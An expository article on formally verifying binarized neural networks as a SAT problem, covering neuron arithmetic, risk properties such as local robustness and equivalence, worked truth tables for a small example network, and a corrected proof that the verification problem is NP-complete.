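# Formal verification of binarized neural networks as a yes-or-no question

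## Binarized neural networks and the terms needed to verify them

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values, usually written +1 and -1. Like any neural network, it consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a fixed number (the weight), adds up the results and passes on a single value. A BNN needs only one bit for each weight and output, while an ordinary network uses real numbers that typically take up 32 bits each. Engineers use BNNs to classify images and sensor signals on devices with little memory or power.

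Verifying a BNN means determining whether any possible input can make the network behave in an unwanted way. The person verifying it specifies the unwanted behaviour as a risk property, which is a relation between an input and the network's output on it. The verification question is whether this property holds for at least one input. If the answer is yes, the network can misbehave; if no, it is safe with respect to that property, though not necessarily with respect to others. Because everything inside a BNN has two values, a program can translate the question into a purely logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

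### Why give up the precision

In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) introduced a way to train such networks because ordinary ones were hard to run on low-power hardware. Much of the energy goes into moving numbers. They cite figures of 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from main memory. One-bit weights and values reduce both the memory needed and the number of memory accesses by a factor of 32. The arithmetic also needs less hardware. On a reprogrammable chip (an FPGA), a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 of the chip's basic cells, while the one-bit gate that replaces it takes up one.

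Binarizing a network lowers its accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best BNN of Courbariaux and colleagues misclassified 0.96% of the test images, against 0.94% for a conventional network. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, their best BNN had an error rate of 10.15%, against 7.62% for the best conventional network they list. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, still call the gap significant for complex tasks and deep networks. They add that most ordinary embedded processors have no native one-bit arithmetic, and that the workarounds often cancel the theoretical gain.

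BNNs are mostly interesting for small, fixed jobs on constrained hardware. A recent example is a chip design for brain implants by Ren, Meyer and Zamani (2026), in *DBNN*. The implant records electrical pulses from several nerve cells at once, and the network decides which cell each pulse came from. The network takes 16 measurements per pulse and runs them through two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each. It then picks one of three cells, with a median accuracy of 98.7%. The hidden layers have 69,632 weights, which fit into less than 9 kilobytes at one bit each and would need about 280 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The design software estimates a power draw of 122 nanowatts.

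Few binarized neural networks (BNNs) are binary throughout. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, define a BNN as a network whose weights and activations (the neuron outputs) are "predominantly binary". Ren and colleagues, for example, feed 8-bit numbers into the first layer and keep higher-precision weights in the last. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, also allow a weight of 0, which amounts to a missing connection. During training, Courbariaux and colleagues keep a real-valued copy of every weight, because the updates are far too small to flip a sign each time. People discard this copy after training and verify the finished network, whose weights are fixed.

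### What one neuron computes

A BNN neuron multiplies each incoming value by its weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. The sum can be zero, and sign(0) is usually defined as +1.

*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) works through an example neuron with five inputs. One input comes from a bias node, a dummy neuron that always outputs +1, so its weight acts as a constant offset. The table shows the computation with +1 and -1 in its upper half and with 1 and 0 in its lower half.

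| | Bias node | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (+1/-1) | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Weight (+1/-1) | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | |
| Product | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | sum is 1, output +1 |
| Value (1/0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight (1/0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| XNOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | three 1s, output 1 |

XNOR is the logical operation that gives 1 when two bits agree and 0 when they differ. Multiplying two numbers that are each +1 or -1 follows the same rule, giving +1 when they match and -1 when they differ. The lower half therefore compares bits, counts the agreements and checks the count against a threshold, without any multiplication.

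The threshold follows from a line of algebra. Suppose m of the n incoming values agree with their weights. The agreements contribute m to the sum and the n - m disagreements take n - m away, so the sum is m - (n - m) = 2m - n. That is zero or more exactly when m is at least n/2. With five values the neuron needs three agreements, and here it has exactly three; the formula gives 2·3 - 5 = 1, the same sum as in the upper half. (Trained networks usually also rescale the sum before taking the sign, a step called batch normalization, which changes the threshold.)

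### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. It has no bias nodes, and all its weights are +1 or -1.

- h1 = sign(x1 + x2 + x3)
- h2 = sign(x1 - x2 - x3)
- h3 = sign(-x1 + x2 - x3)
- y = sign(h1 + h2 + h3)

Every sum has three terms, each +1 or -1, so it is always odd and the rule for sign(0) never comes into play. Three inputs with two values each make eight cases:

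| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In every row, y = -x1·x2·x3, so y is +1 exactly when an even number of inputs are +1 (none or two). Flipping any one input always flips the output.

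A single neuron could not compute this function, even with arbitrary real weights and an offset b. Suppose one could, and add up its sums over the four inputs on which y is +1. Each of x1, x2 and x3 is +1 twice and -1 twice among these inputs, so the weighted parts cancel and the total is 4b. The total over the other four inputs is also 4b, for the same reason. But the first total would have to be zero or more and the second below zero, which is impossible. The function therefore needs a hidden layer, and the network's overall behaviour is not obvious from looking at one neuron.

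In 0/1 form, with 1 as true and 0 as false, each neuron is true when at least two of its three conditions are true. The conditions are x1, x2 and x3 for h1; x1, not-x2 and not-x3 for h2; and not-x1, x2 and not-x3 for h3. For y, they are the hidden neurons h1, h2 and h3.

The +1/-1 and 0/1 forms are interchangeable only if the threshold changes along with the values. Kim and Luedtke convert a 0/1 value u back into +1/-1 form as 2u - 1, so the sum in h1 becomes 2(u1 + u2 + u3) - 3, which is zero or more when at least two of the u's are 1. Putting 0s and 1s directly into the original formula gives the test u1 + u2 + u3 ≥ 0, which is always true, and so leads to verifying a different network. This is a practical risk because authors mix conventions. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use 0/1 for the neuron outputs and +1/-1 for the weights,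 as do Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025).

### Why running the network does not settle the question

The table above is a complete verification of the small network, because any question about the network's inputs and outputs can be answered from the eight rows. But each additional input doubles the number of rows. Cheng and colleagues point out that a BNN with 1,000 binary inputs has 2^1000 input configurations, a number with 302 digits. The brain-implant network has fewer possible inputs, but its sixteen 8-bit measurements still allow 2^128 of them, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

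In practice, people test networks on a sample of inputs. A test like the one behind the 98.7% estimates how often the network is right on data resembling the test data. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a particular failure cannot happen. Suppose the small network must never output +1 when x1 and x2 are both -1. Only the last of the eight rows breaks this rule, so a tester who had tried the other seven would have found no violation. With 1,000 inputs and a single bad configuration, a billion random tests would hit it with a probability of about 10^-292.

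A more directed approach is to search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them. Many algorithms generate such inputs, and they far outperform random testing because they use the network's structure to guide the search. Kim and Luedtke describe one for BNNs, published by Khalil and colleagues in 2019, which starts from the desired wrong answer and works backwards through the layers, solving a small optimization problem at each. It is good at finding attacks, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

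A successful attack establishes a yes as well as a verifier does, because anyone can run the network on the input the attack found and confirm that it fails. The verifier's only advantage is that it can also establish a no, meaning that no such input exists.

### SAT, CNF, NP and exact methods

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If such an assignment exists, the formula is satisfiable and solvers report SAT; otherwise, it is unsatisfiable and they report UNSAT. For example, "(a or b) and (not-a or b)" is satisfiable because setting b to true makes it true whatever a is. Adding "and not-b" makes it unsatisfiable because b must then be false, so the first bracket requires a to be true and the second requires it to be false.

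That formula is already in conjunctive normal form (CNF), the format most SAT solvers expect. A CNF formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of variables or negated variables joined by "or". An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item in every clause true. A program can convert any logical formula to CNF, adding extra variables if necessary.

A witness for a verification question is an input on which the risk property holds. If the question is whether the small network can ever output +1, then x1 = +1, x2 = +1, x3 = -1 is a witness, which we can confirm by evaluating the four formulas once. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks*, ask the same question for BNNs in general and observe that checking a witness always takes a single run of the network, however long the witness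 took to find.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a witness that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The definition doesn't require a quick way to find the witness or to check a no answer. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT and BNN verification are both NP-complete.

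No known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem, and nobody has proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP were proved, SAT solvers could still work fine on the problems people care about. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Jia and Rinard likewise note that in practice solvers routinely handle formulas of industrial size.

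An exact method is sound, meaning that its yes and no answers are both correct, and complete, meaning that it always reaches one of them given enough time. Many neural network verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. They replace the network with an approximation that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. If the approximation cannot violate the property being checked, neither can the network. Otherwise, the method cannot answer yes or no, because the violation may be something only the approximation can do.

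The small network shows how this happens. Suppose the question is whether y can be +1 when x1 is +1 and x2 equals x3. Only the first and fourth rows of the table meet these conditions, and y is -1 in both, so the answer is no. A method that looks at each hidden neuron separately finds that h1 and h2 can each take either value and that h3 is always -1. The output would be +1 if h1 and h2 were both +1, and the method cannot rule this out because it discards the information that h1 and h2 are never both +1 on these inputs.

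Jia and Rinard point out that it is possible to build adversarial examples for networks with real-valued weights even after an exact verifier has certified those networks as robust, because the verifier assumes ideal real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. The binary layers of a BNN need no rounding because every sum in them is a whole number.

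## How to state the risk property and the question

Cheng and colleagues define the problem as follows. Take a trained BNN, called N, and a relation φ_risk between its inputs and outputs that describes the unwanted behaviour. The question is then:

*Does an input a exist such that φ_risk(a, N(a)) holds?*

Here N(a) is the network's output on a. The matching safety claim is the negation:

*For every input a, φ_risk(a, N(a)) does not hold.*

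Solvers work on the question rather than the claim because a single input is enough to answer the question with a yes. An answer of SAT refutes the safety claim, and UNSAT proves it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same switch for neural networks in general and uses the word "counterexample" for the input that the solver looks for. A counterexample to the safety claim is the same input as a witness for the question.

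The two answers are easy to reverse. Kim and Luedtke phrase the problem so that the answer is "true" if no misclassified input exists, which corresponds to UNSAT. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) state a theorem that a network satisfies a property exactly when the negated condition is satisfiable. It should read "unsatisfiable", as they explain earlier in the paper. It helps to test an unfamiliar tool first on a question with a known answer.

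### Two questions about the small network

We can ask two such questions about the small network. In the first, the risk property is "x1 = +1 and x2 = +1 and y = -1". The conditions on x1 and x2 are the precondition, which determines the inputs to consider, and y = -1 is the bad output. The input (+1, +1, +1) satisfies the precondition and gives y = -1, so it is a witness and the answer is yes.

The second is the question that the approximate method could not settle, with the risk property "x1 = +1 and x2 = x3 and y = +1". This property has no witness, so the answer is no. This also follows from the formula y = -x1·x2·x3, without the table. If x2 equals x3, their product is +1, so y = -x1, which is -1 because x1 = +1.

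### Why the precondition needs "and"

People tend to think of safety as a rule, such as "if x1 = +1 and x2 = x3, then y = -1". This is correct as a claim about all inputs. The most common mistake is to keep the if-then form when switching to the existence question and write "if x1 = +1 and x2 = x3, then y = +1".

In logic, "if P then Q" means "not-P or Q", so it is true whenever P is false. The table compares the two versions of the second question.

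| Input (x1, x2, x3) | y | Precondition holds | Precondition **and** y = +1 | **If** precondition **then** y = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | -1 | yes | false | false |
| (+1, +1, -1) | +1 | no | false | true |
| (+1, -1, +1) | +1 | no | false | true |
| (+1, -1, -1) | -1 | yes | false | false |
| (-1, +1, +1) | +1 | no | false | true |
| (-1, +1, -1) | -1 | no | false | true |
| (-1, -1, +1) | -1 | no | false | true |
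| (-1, -1, -1) | +1 | no | false | true |

No input satisfies the "and" version, which is correct. Six inputs satisfy the "if-then" version, including all four with x1 = -1, which would satisfy it whatever the network computed. A solver might return (-1, +1, -1), which lies outside the precondition and doesn't produce the bad output.

The correct formula is the negation of the safety rule. An if-then statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Xie and colleagues state their safety claim as "if the precondition holds and y is the network's output, then y is acceptable", so they give the solver "the precondition holds and y is the network's output and y is not acceptable".

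The mistake causes false alarms rather than false reassurance, because the if-then formula is unsatisfiable only if every input meets the precondition and none produces the bad output. A user can catch it by checking whether the returned input meets the precondition. The mistake appears even in the printed proof by Cheng and colleagues that BNN verification is NP-complete. Narodytska and colleagues make a related slip when they define "A implies B" to mean that "not-A or B" is satisfiable. By that definition, any statement that can be false implies its own opposite. The definition should require "not-A or B" to be true under every assignment. False reassurance comes from a different error, writing a precondition that no input can meet, because the answer is then no for every network.

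Some input formats make the if-then mistake harder to commit. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a standard language for verification questions about neural networks. The user lists assertions, and the solver looks for an input that makes all of them true at once, so separate assertions are automatically joined by "and". The language has "and", "or" and numerical comparisons, but no "if-then". With X as the input and Y as the output, both numbered from 0, the second question becomes:

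```
(assert (== X[0] 1))
(assert (== X[1] X[2]))
(assert (== Y[0] 1))
```

### The main kinds of risk property

The table lists the most common properties. Here g is a fixed reference input, such as a particular photograph, and N(g) is the network's output for g.

| Kind | Risk property | Networks in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes score high at once | score_stop(a) ≥ k and score_priority(a) ≥ k | one |
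| Local robustness, Hamming distance | a and g differ in at most r positions, and N(a) ≠ N(g) | one |
| Local robustness, maximum change | no a_i differs from g_i by more than ε, and N(a) ≠ N(g) | one |
| Universal perturbation | no τ_i is larger than ε in size, and N(g_j + τ) ≠ label_j for at least a share ρ of the images g_1, ..., g_m | m copies |
| Equivalence | N1(a) ≠ N2(a) | one of each |
| Fairness | a and b differ only in a sensitive input, and N(a) ≠ N(b) | two copies |

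The first row comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose example is a network that classifies one image as both a stop sign and a priority road sign with high confidence. This property has no precondition. It is also unusual in that it doesn't require knowing the image's correct label, since no sign is both.

Local robustness is the most studied property. Yang and colleagues limit the Hamming distance, the number of positions where two inputs differ. Narodytska and colleagues instead limit how much each pixel can change. A per-pixel limit is useless for inputs that are only +1 or -1, because flipping a value changes it by 2, so a limit below 2 allows no change and a limit of 2 or more allows every input. The measures suit different data and cover very different numbers of inputs. An image of 784 black-or-white pixels has about 80 million neighbours within a Hamming distance of 3. A greyscale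 image of the same size can have up to 3^784 neighbours, a number with 375 digits, when each pixel can change by at most one brightness level.

The small network is not locally robust at any input, even at a Hamming distance of 1, because flipping any one coordinate flips the output. For g = (+1, +1, +1), all three inputs at distance 1 are witnesses.

Papers also differ on what the network's answer should match. Kim and Luedtke use the class the network itself assigned to g, as in the table, while Narodytska and colleagues use the true label of g. Under the second definition, if the network already misclassifies g, the unchanged g counts as a witness. A robustness rate calculated that way mixes ordinary errors with sensitivity to small changes.

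The allowed changes can be large. Goyal and Dutta consider occlusion, in which a rectangle of fixed size covers part of the image and the pixels outside it stay the same. The risk property is that some position of the rectangle, with some values for the pixels under it, changes the classification. The covered pixels can take different values in the non-uniform version but must all share one value in the uniform version.

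A universal perturbation is one fixed change τ that works on many images. The formula needs a copy of the network for each image, because each image produces its own hidden values, but all the copies share the same τ. Narodytska and colleagues add a true/false variable for each image, which is true if the network misclassifies it, and require at least a fraction ρ of these variables to be true. In the small network, if "the same change" means flipping the same positions, flipping x1 alone changes the output on all eight inputs.

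Equivalence matters when someone has compressed or altered a trained network and wants to know whether it still behaves the same. A witness is an input for which the two versions give different outputs, and UNSAT means they are equivalent. Suppose someone replaces h2 in the small network with sign(-x1 - x2 + x3). The new neuron gives a different value on four of the eight inputs, but y is the same on all eight, so the networks are equivalent, although comparing their weights or hidden values would suggest they are not. Narodytska and colleagues suggest using the same formula to check whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating, affects a network's decisions.

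For fairness, the witness is a pair of inputs, such as two loan applicants who differ only in sex and get different decisions. The definition by Cheng and colleagues has a single input a, but it still covers this case because two copies of the network count as one larger network that takes both inputs and gives both outputs.

Until recently, users had to build that larger network themselves. Roy and colleagues explain that version 1.0 of their language allowed only one network per question, so people merged the copies into one file before verification. The merged file therefore differed from the deployed one, and the solver could not reuse results about one copy for the others. Version 2.0 lets users declare that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as after retraining.

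A yes can be the desired answer. *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* (Narodytska, 2018) describes a BNN that takes a black-and-white image of a porous material and predicts how substances spread through it. To design a material with given properties, Narodytska and others then looked for an image that would produce the corresponding prediction, and they found such images at 16 by 16 pixels. The formula has the same form as a risk property, but the witness is the design they wanted.

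### Output bits, scores and ties

The output neuron of the small network applies the sign function, so a property can refer to the output only through the bit y. A network with several classes usually skips this step, keeps the whole-number sums as scores and picks the class with the highest score. A property about bits and a property about scores can have different answers. For example, the score h1 + h2 + h3 in the small network can be -3, -1, +1 or +3. "x1 = -1 and y = +1" has two witnesses, but "x1 = -1 and the score is +3" has none.

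Cheng and colleagues define a BNN's outputs as +1 or -1, but they omit the sign function in the output layer and test properties such as "out1 ≥ 18 and out2 ≥ 18". They assume that users state properties in 0/1 form, so these thresholds appear to count how many incoming bits agree with their weights. With 100 incoming bits, 18 agreements give a score of 2·18 - 100 = -64 in +1/-1 form, and random bits would agree about 50 times. A yes at a threshold of 18 or 30 therefore gives little indication of high confidence, although a yes at 60 or 90 does indicate it.

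On their network for handwritten digits, the answer was yes at 60 and no at 90. On a traffic-sign network, the solver ran out of time at the equivalent of 60. The no at 90 for digits may follow from the output layer's weights alone. Suppose the weights of the two output neurons differ in d of the 100 places. At each of those places, the incoming bit agrees with exactly one of the two neurons. At the other 100 - d places, it agrees with both or neither. The two counts therefore add up to at most d + 2(100 - d) = 200 - d, so both can reach 90 only if d is at most 20. For any pair of classes whose weights differ in more than 20 places, the answer is no whatever the hidden layers compute, so a threshold of 90 mainly tests the last layer.

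Whole-number scores also tie more often than real-valued ones. Suppose the small network has two classes, A with the score h1 + h2 + h3 and B with the score h1 - h2 - h3. The difference between them is 2(h2 + h3), so the scores tie whenever h2 and h3 differ, which happens on four of the eight inputs. On (+1, -1, -1), for example, both scores are -1, so whether the network can choose B depends on the rule for ties.

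Kim and Luedtke count an input as misclassified only if a rival class scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as safe. Narodytska and colleagues assume for simplicity that ties do not occur. Taken literally, their constraints require the output on a tied input to be two labels at once, which is impossible, so the search skips that input. Deployed software still has to return one class, and many libraries return whichever tied class comes first in the list. If that class is wrong, the network fails on an input that neither formulation counts as misclassified. The safest choice is to write the deployed program's own tie rule into the property.

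### Which inputs count as valid

None of the three VNN-LIB assertions above limits the inputs to +1 and -1. If the declared type allows any whole number, the solver can set x1 = 1 and x2 = x3 = 0. Then h1 = sign(1) = +1, h2 = sign(1) = +1 and h3 = sign(-1) = -1, so y = +1. This assignment meets all three assertions, and the answer changes from no to yes because of an input that the network can never receive. The user has to add an assertion for each input that limits it to +1 or -1.

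The same applies to images. Kim and Luedtke allow only multiples of 1/q between 0 and 1, where q depends on how finely the data distinguish brightness levels. Narodytska and colleagues require every pixel of the changed image to stay between a lower and an upper bound. As a result, a universal perturbation that brightens a certain pixel cannot count as fooling the network on any image where that pixel is already fully white, even though an attacker would simply leave the pixel white.

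Limits of this kind exclude impossible inputs but still allow every pattern of pixels. Nearly all such patterns look like static, so a witness may be an image that no camera will ever take. Xie and colleagues ran into this problem with ordinary networks, not BNNs, when they searched for inputs that a digit classifier would assign to a given class with low confidence. The witnesses were often random noise, and the team could not find one that looked close to the original data. Narodytska also warns that searching for inputs with a given output will produce many noisy images unless the user constrains the inputs.

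The objection applies only to a yes. If the answer is no over all patterns, it is also no for the real images among them. A noisy witness can still matter, since a broken sensor can produce static and an attacker may be able to feed the network anything. But for a system that receives only road scenes through a working camera, a yes based on static is little evidence of how it will behave.

Some properties are pointless to check over the full set of bit patterns. One is global robustness, which means that no small change to any valid input changes the network's decision. Narodytska defines it using the true label of every input, but nobody has a formula for the true labels, so in practice the user has to compare two copies of the network on neighbouring inputs. If a network with binary inputs gives at least two different outputs, you can get from an input with one output to an input with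 another by flipping one bit at a time. The output must change at some step, and the inputs before and after that step differ in a single bit. So over all bit patterns, only a network that always gives the same output is globally robust, even at a Hamming distance of 1. The property can hold for a useful network only if the valid inputs leave gaps between the classes.

### Keeping witnesses realistic

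The usual reply to the objection is local robustness. If the reference image is real and the allowed change is small, the witness will still look like a real image. The formula stays simple, and its meaning does not depend on any further model. However, Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls the specification the main weakness of robustness verification because it covers only the surroundings of a finite set of examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports that the verified regions around reference images were too small to include images from the test set, so a proof about one handwritten 7 did not cover another person's 7. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes the approach as "simple but extremely overfitted".

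*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes a different kind of region, made up of all inputs that switch a chosen set of neurons on or off in the same way. Such regions can be much larger than a neighbourhood measured in pixel values. They included 84% of the MNIST data, and the other 16% got no guarantee. This should suit BNNs well, because their hidden neurons have only two values, so a pattern is a list of conditions such as "h1 = +1 and h3 = -1". The property then has to refer to hidden neurons as well as inputs and outputs, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows.

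Another option is to restrict the domain with a second network that has learned what real inputs look like. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Autoencoders usually reproduce inputs badly when they are unlike the training data, so they required the reproduction to be close to the original. The witnesses they show from this version are much more meaningful than the noise. *VeriFlow* (2024) uses a flow model, which estimates how probable each input is, so the user can limit the search to a region of typical inputs with a chosen total probability. Fijalkow proposes using a network that generates realistic images instead.

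A second network can also express preconditions that nobody could write down in terms of pixels. Xie and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign is in view. No one can write a formula that defines every possible picture of a stop sign, which is why recognising one takes machine learning. They therefore train a separate stop-sign detector and search for an image on which the detector outputs "yes" and the driving network does not output "decelerate". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) does something similar for "road strongly bending to the right", but attaches the detector to neurons near the driving network's output, so the search does not have to start from the pixels. It also limits the search to a region built from the neuron values that occurred on the training data, so a "no" answer applies only while the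 network's neuron values stay inside that region.

All these methods make the answer depend on the second network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the guarantee depends on the quality of the network used in the specification. That network's more serious error is to reject a real image on which the main network fails, because the solver may then answer no, and nobody can tell from the result that an image was missed. If it accepts static as realistic, the solver may return a useless witness, but a person can see and discard it. With a stop-sign detector, a witness shows only that the two networks disagree, and either could be wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same errors.

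The second network also makes the formula larger. To keep the autoencoder experiments manageable, Xie and colleagues shrank the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14, and gave the classifier and the autoencoder a single hidden layer of ten neurons each. For a BNN, an ordinary autoencoder would also bring real-valued arithmetic back into an otherwise purely logical formula. The autoencoder would have to be binarized too, which would probably make it worse at distinguishing realistic inputs from unrealistic ones.

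## Why the question is NP-complete

BNN verification is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP translates into it. Membership in NP takes a few lines to prove. Proving NP-hardness requires a construction, and the published one needs a correction.

### Membership in NP

The witness is the risky input. Checking it means running the network on it and evaluating the risk property on the input and the output. Cheng and colleagues note that this takes time linear in the size of the network and of the property. The hidden layers of the brain-implant network require about 70,000 multiplications by +1 or -1.

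The argument assumes that the property is also quick to evaluate. The common risk properties are, since fairness needs two runs of the network and a universal perturbation needs one run per image. But it is easy to write a property that is not, such as "N(a) = +1, and N(b) = +1 for every b that differs from a in at most a tenth of its positions". With 1,000 inputs, checking a single candidate a by running the network on every such b would take more than 10^139 runs. Checking the witness is then itself a verification question, and the proof of membership in NP no longer works.

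The witness must also be short. A BNN with n binary inputs has n-bit witnesses, so this requirement needs no further proof. Real-valued inputs do need one, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. The original proof for ReLU networks, the standard kind whose neurons pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0, relied on guessing an input and running the network, but it set no limit on the length of the guess. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found this gap in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

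The repair uses a different witness, a list of which neurons have a negative sum. Given this list, the network reduces to a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The repair works for any activation function made of straight pieces. The sign function has two flat pieces, so the result also covers BNNs whose first layer takes real numbers as input.

### One neuron per clause

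Verifiers translate a BNN question into a SAT formula, which shows only that verification is no harder than SAT. To show that it is at least as hard, one has to translate a formula into a BNN. Cheng and colleagues start from 3SAT, the version of SAT in which every clause has exactly three literals (variables or negated variables). 3SAT is NP-complete, so any problem that can express it is NP-hard.

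Take a formula with variables x1 to xm and n clauses. The network has one input per variable, with +1 for true and -1 for false, plus an extra input x_{m+1} and a bias node. It has a single layer of n neurons, one for each clause, wired as follows:

1. If the clause contains a variable without "not", connect that input to the neuron with weight -1.
2. If the clause contains the variable with "not", use weight +1.
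3. Connect the extra input with weight -1.
4. Connect the bias node with weight -1.

The other inputs have no connection to this neuron. Cheng and colleagues give the example of six variables and the clause (x3 or not-x5 or x6), which becomes

sign(-x3 + x5 - x6 - x7 - 1).

Suppose x7 is +1. Each true literal then contributes -1 to the sum and each false literal +1.

| True literals in the clause | Sum of the three literal terms | Whole sum | Output |
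|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| 2 | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| 3 | -3 | -5 | -1 |

The neuron outputs +1 only if x3 is false, x5 is true and x6 is false, which is the one combination that violates its clause. So the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input with x_{m+1} = +1 makes every neuron output -1.

The extra input x7 is needed because the bias node alone gives too small an offset. Without x7, a clause with one true literal would have the sum 1 - 1 = 0, and since sign(0) is +1, the clause would set off the alarm even though it is satisfied.

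A program can translate a 3SAT formula into a network in one pass. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 101 inputs, 400 neurons and 2,000 weights. A fast method for verifying BNNs could therefore be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

### The mistake in the printed proof and its repair

Cheng and colleagues write the risk property for this network as the implication "if x_{m+1} = +1, then all neurons output -1". This is the if-then mistake described earlier. Any input with x_{m+1} = -1 makes the implication true, whatever the neurons output, so the answer to the verification question is always yes, regardless of the formula.

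The failure occurs with an unsatisfiable formula made of the eight clauses that contain x1, x2 and x3 in every combination of negations, from (x1 or x2 or x3) to (not-x1 or not-x2 or not-x3). Every assignment violates exactly one clause. For example, setting all three variables to true violates the last one. The corresponding network has four inputs and eight neurons. On the input (+1, +1, +1, -1), the "if" part is false because x4 is -1, so the implication holds and the answer is yes, when it should be no.

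Replacing the implication with a conjunction repairs the proof:

*x_{m+1} = +1 and all neurons output -1.*

In the example, x4 must now be +1. For each of the eight assignments to the other inputs, exactly one neuron then outputs +1, so no input satisfies the property, and the theorem still holds.

The condition on x_{m+1} is unnecessary, and requiring all neurons to output -1 would have been enough. If x_{m+1} is -1, every sum in the table rises by 2, and a neuron outputs -1 only when at least two of its literals are true. An input that makes every neuron output -1 therefore satisfies the formula whatever the value of x_{m+1}.

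A simpler version reverses the weights, with +1 for a plain variable, -1 for a negated one and +1 for the bias, and leaves out the extra input. A clause with t true literals then has the sum 2t - 2. This is negative only when t is 0, and sign(0) is +1, which covers the case where t is 1. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when its clause is true. The risk property is "all neurons output +1", and there is no precondition.

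These networks leave out most connections, while many BNNs connect every neuron to every input with weight +1 or -1. Full connection does not make the question easier, because doubling the inputs, as Sälzer and Lange do for ReLU networks, can simulate a missing connection. Each variable gets two inputs, p and q, and the property requires q = -p. If a neuron gives both inputs the same weight, they cancel and the variable has no effect, while opposite weights make the variable count twice. The literal terms of a clause then add up to -6, -2, +2 or +6, and an offset of +2 separates -6 from the rest. The bias node supplies half of that offset, and an extra input that the property fixes at +1 supplies the other half.

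### Moving the formula into the network

In this reduction, the network checks each clause separately, and the property requires all of them to be satisfied. In Goyal and Dutta's reduction, the network also combines the results into a single output, so the question is only whether that output can be +1.

They build the logical operations from neurons. A weight of -1 gives "not". The "or" of three literals is sign(l1 + l2 + l3 + 2), which is -1 only if all three are -1. The "and" of m clauses is sign(C1 + ... + Cm - (m - 1)). If all clauses are true, the sum is m - (m - 1) = 1. One false clause lowers it by 2, to -1. (Their text gives the output of this neuron as -1 in both cases, which is a slip; the formula is correct.)

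The small network with three inputs already has the right weights for this. As it stands, each of its neurons needs two of its three conditions to be true. Adding 2 to the sum lowers the requirement to one, which is "or", and subtracting 2 raises it to three, which is "and":

- h1 = sign(x1 + x2 + x3 + 2), which is "x1 or x2 or x3"
- h2 = sign(x1 - x2 - x3 + 2), which is "x1 or not-x2 or not-x3"
- h3 = sign(-x1 + x2 - x3 + 2), which is "not-x1 or x2 or not-x3"
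- y = sign(h1 + h2 + h3 - 2), which is "h1 and h2 and h3"

Each clause excludes one input: (-1, -1, -1) for h1, (-1, +1, +1) for h2 and (+1, -1, +1) for h3. The altered network outputs +1 on the other five inputs. It can output +1 exactly when the three-clause formula is satisfiable, and the construction works for any number of variables and clauses.

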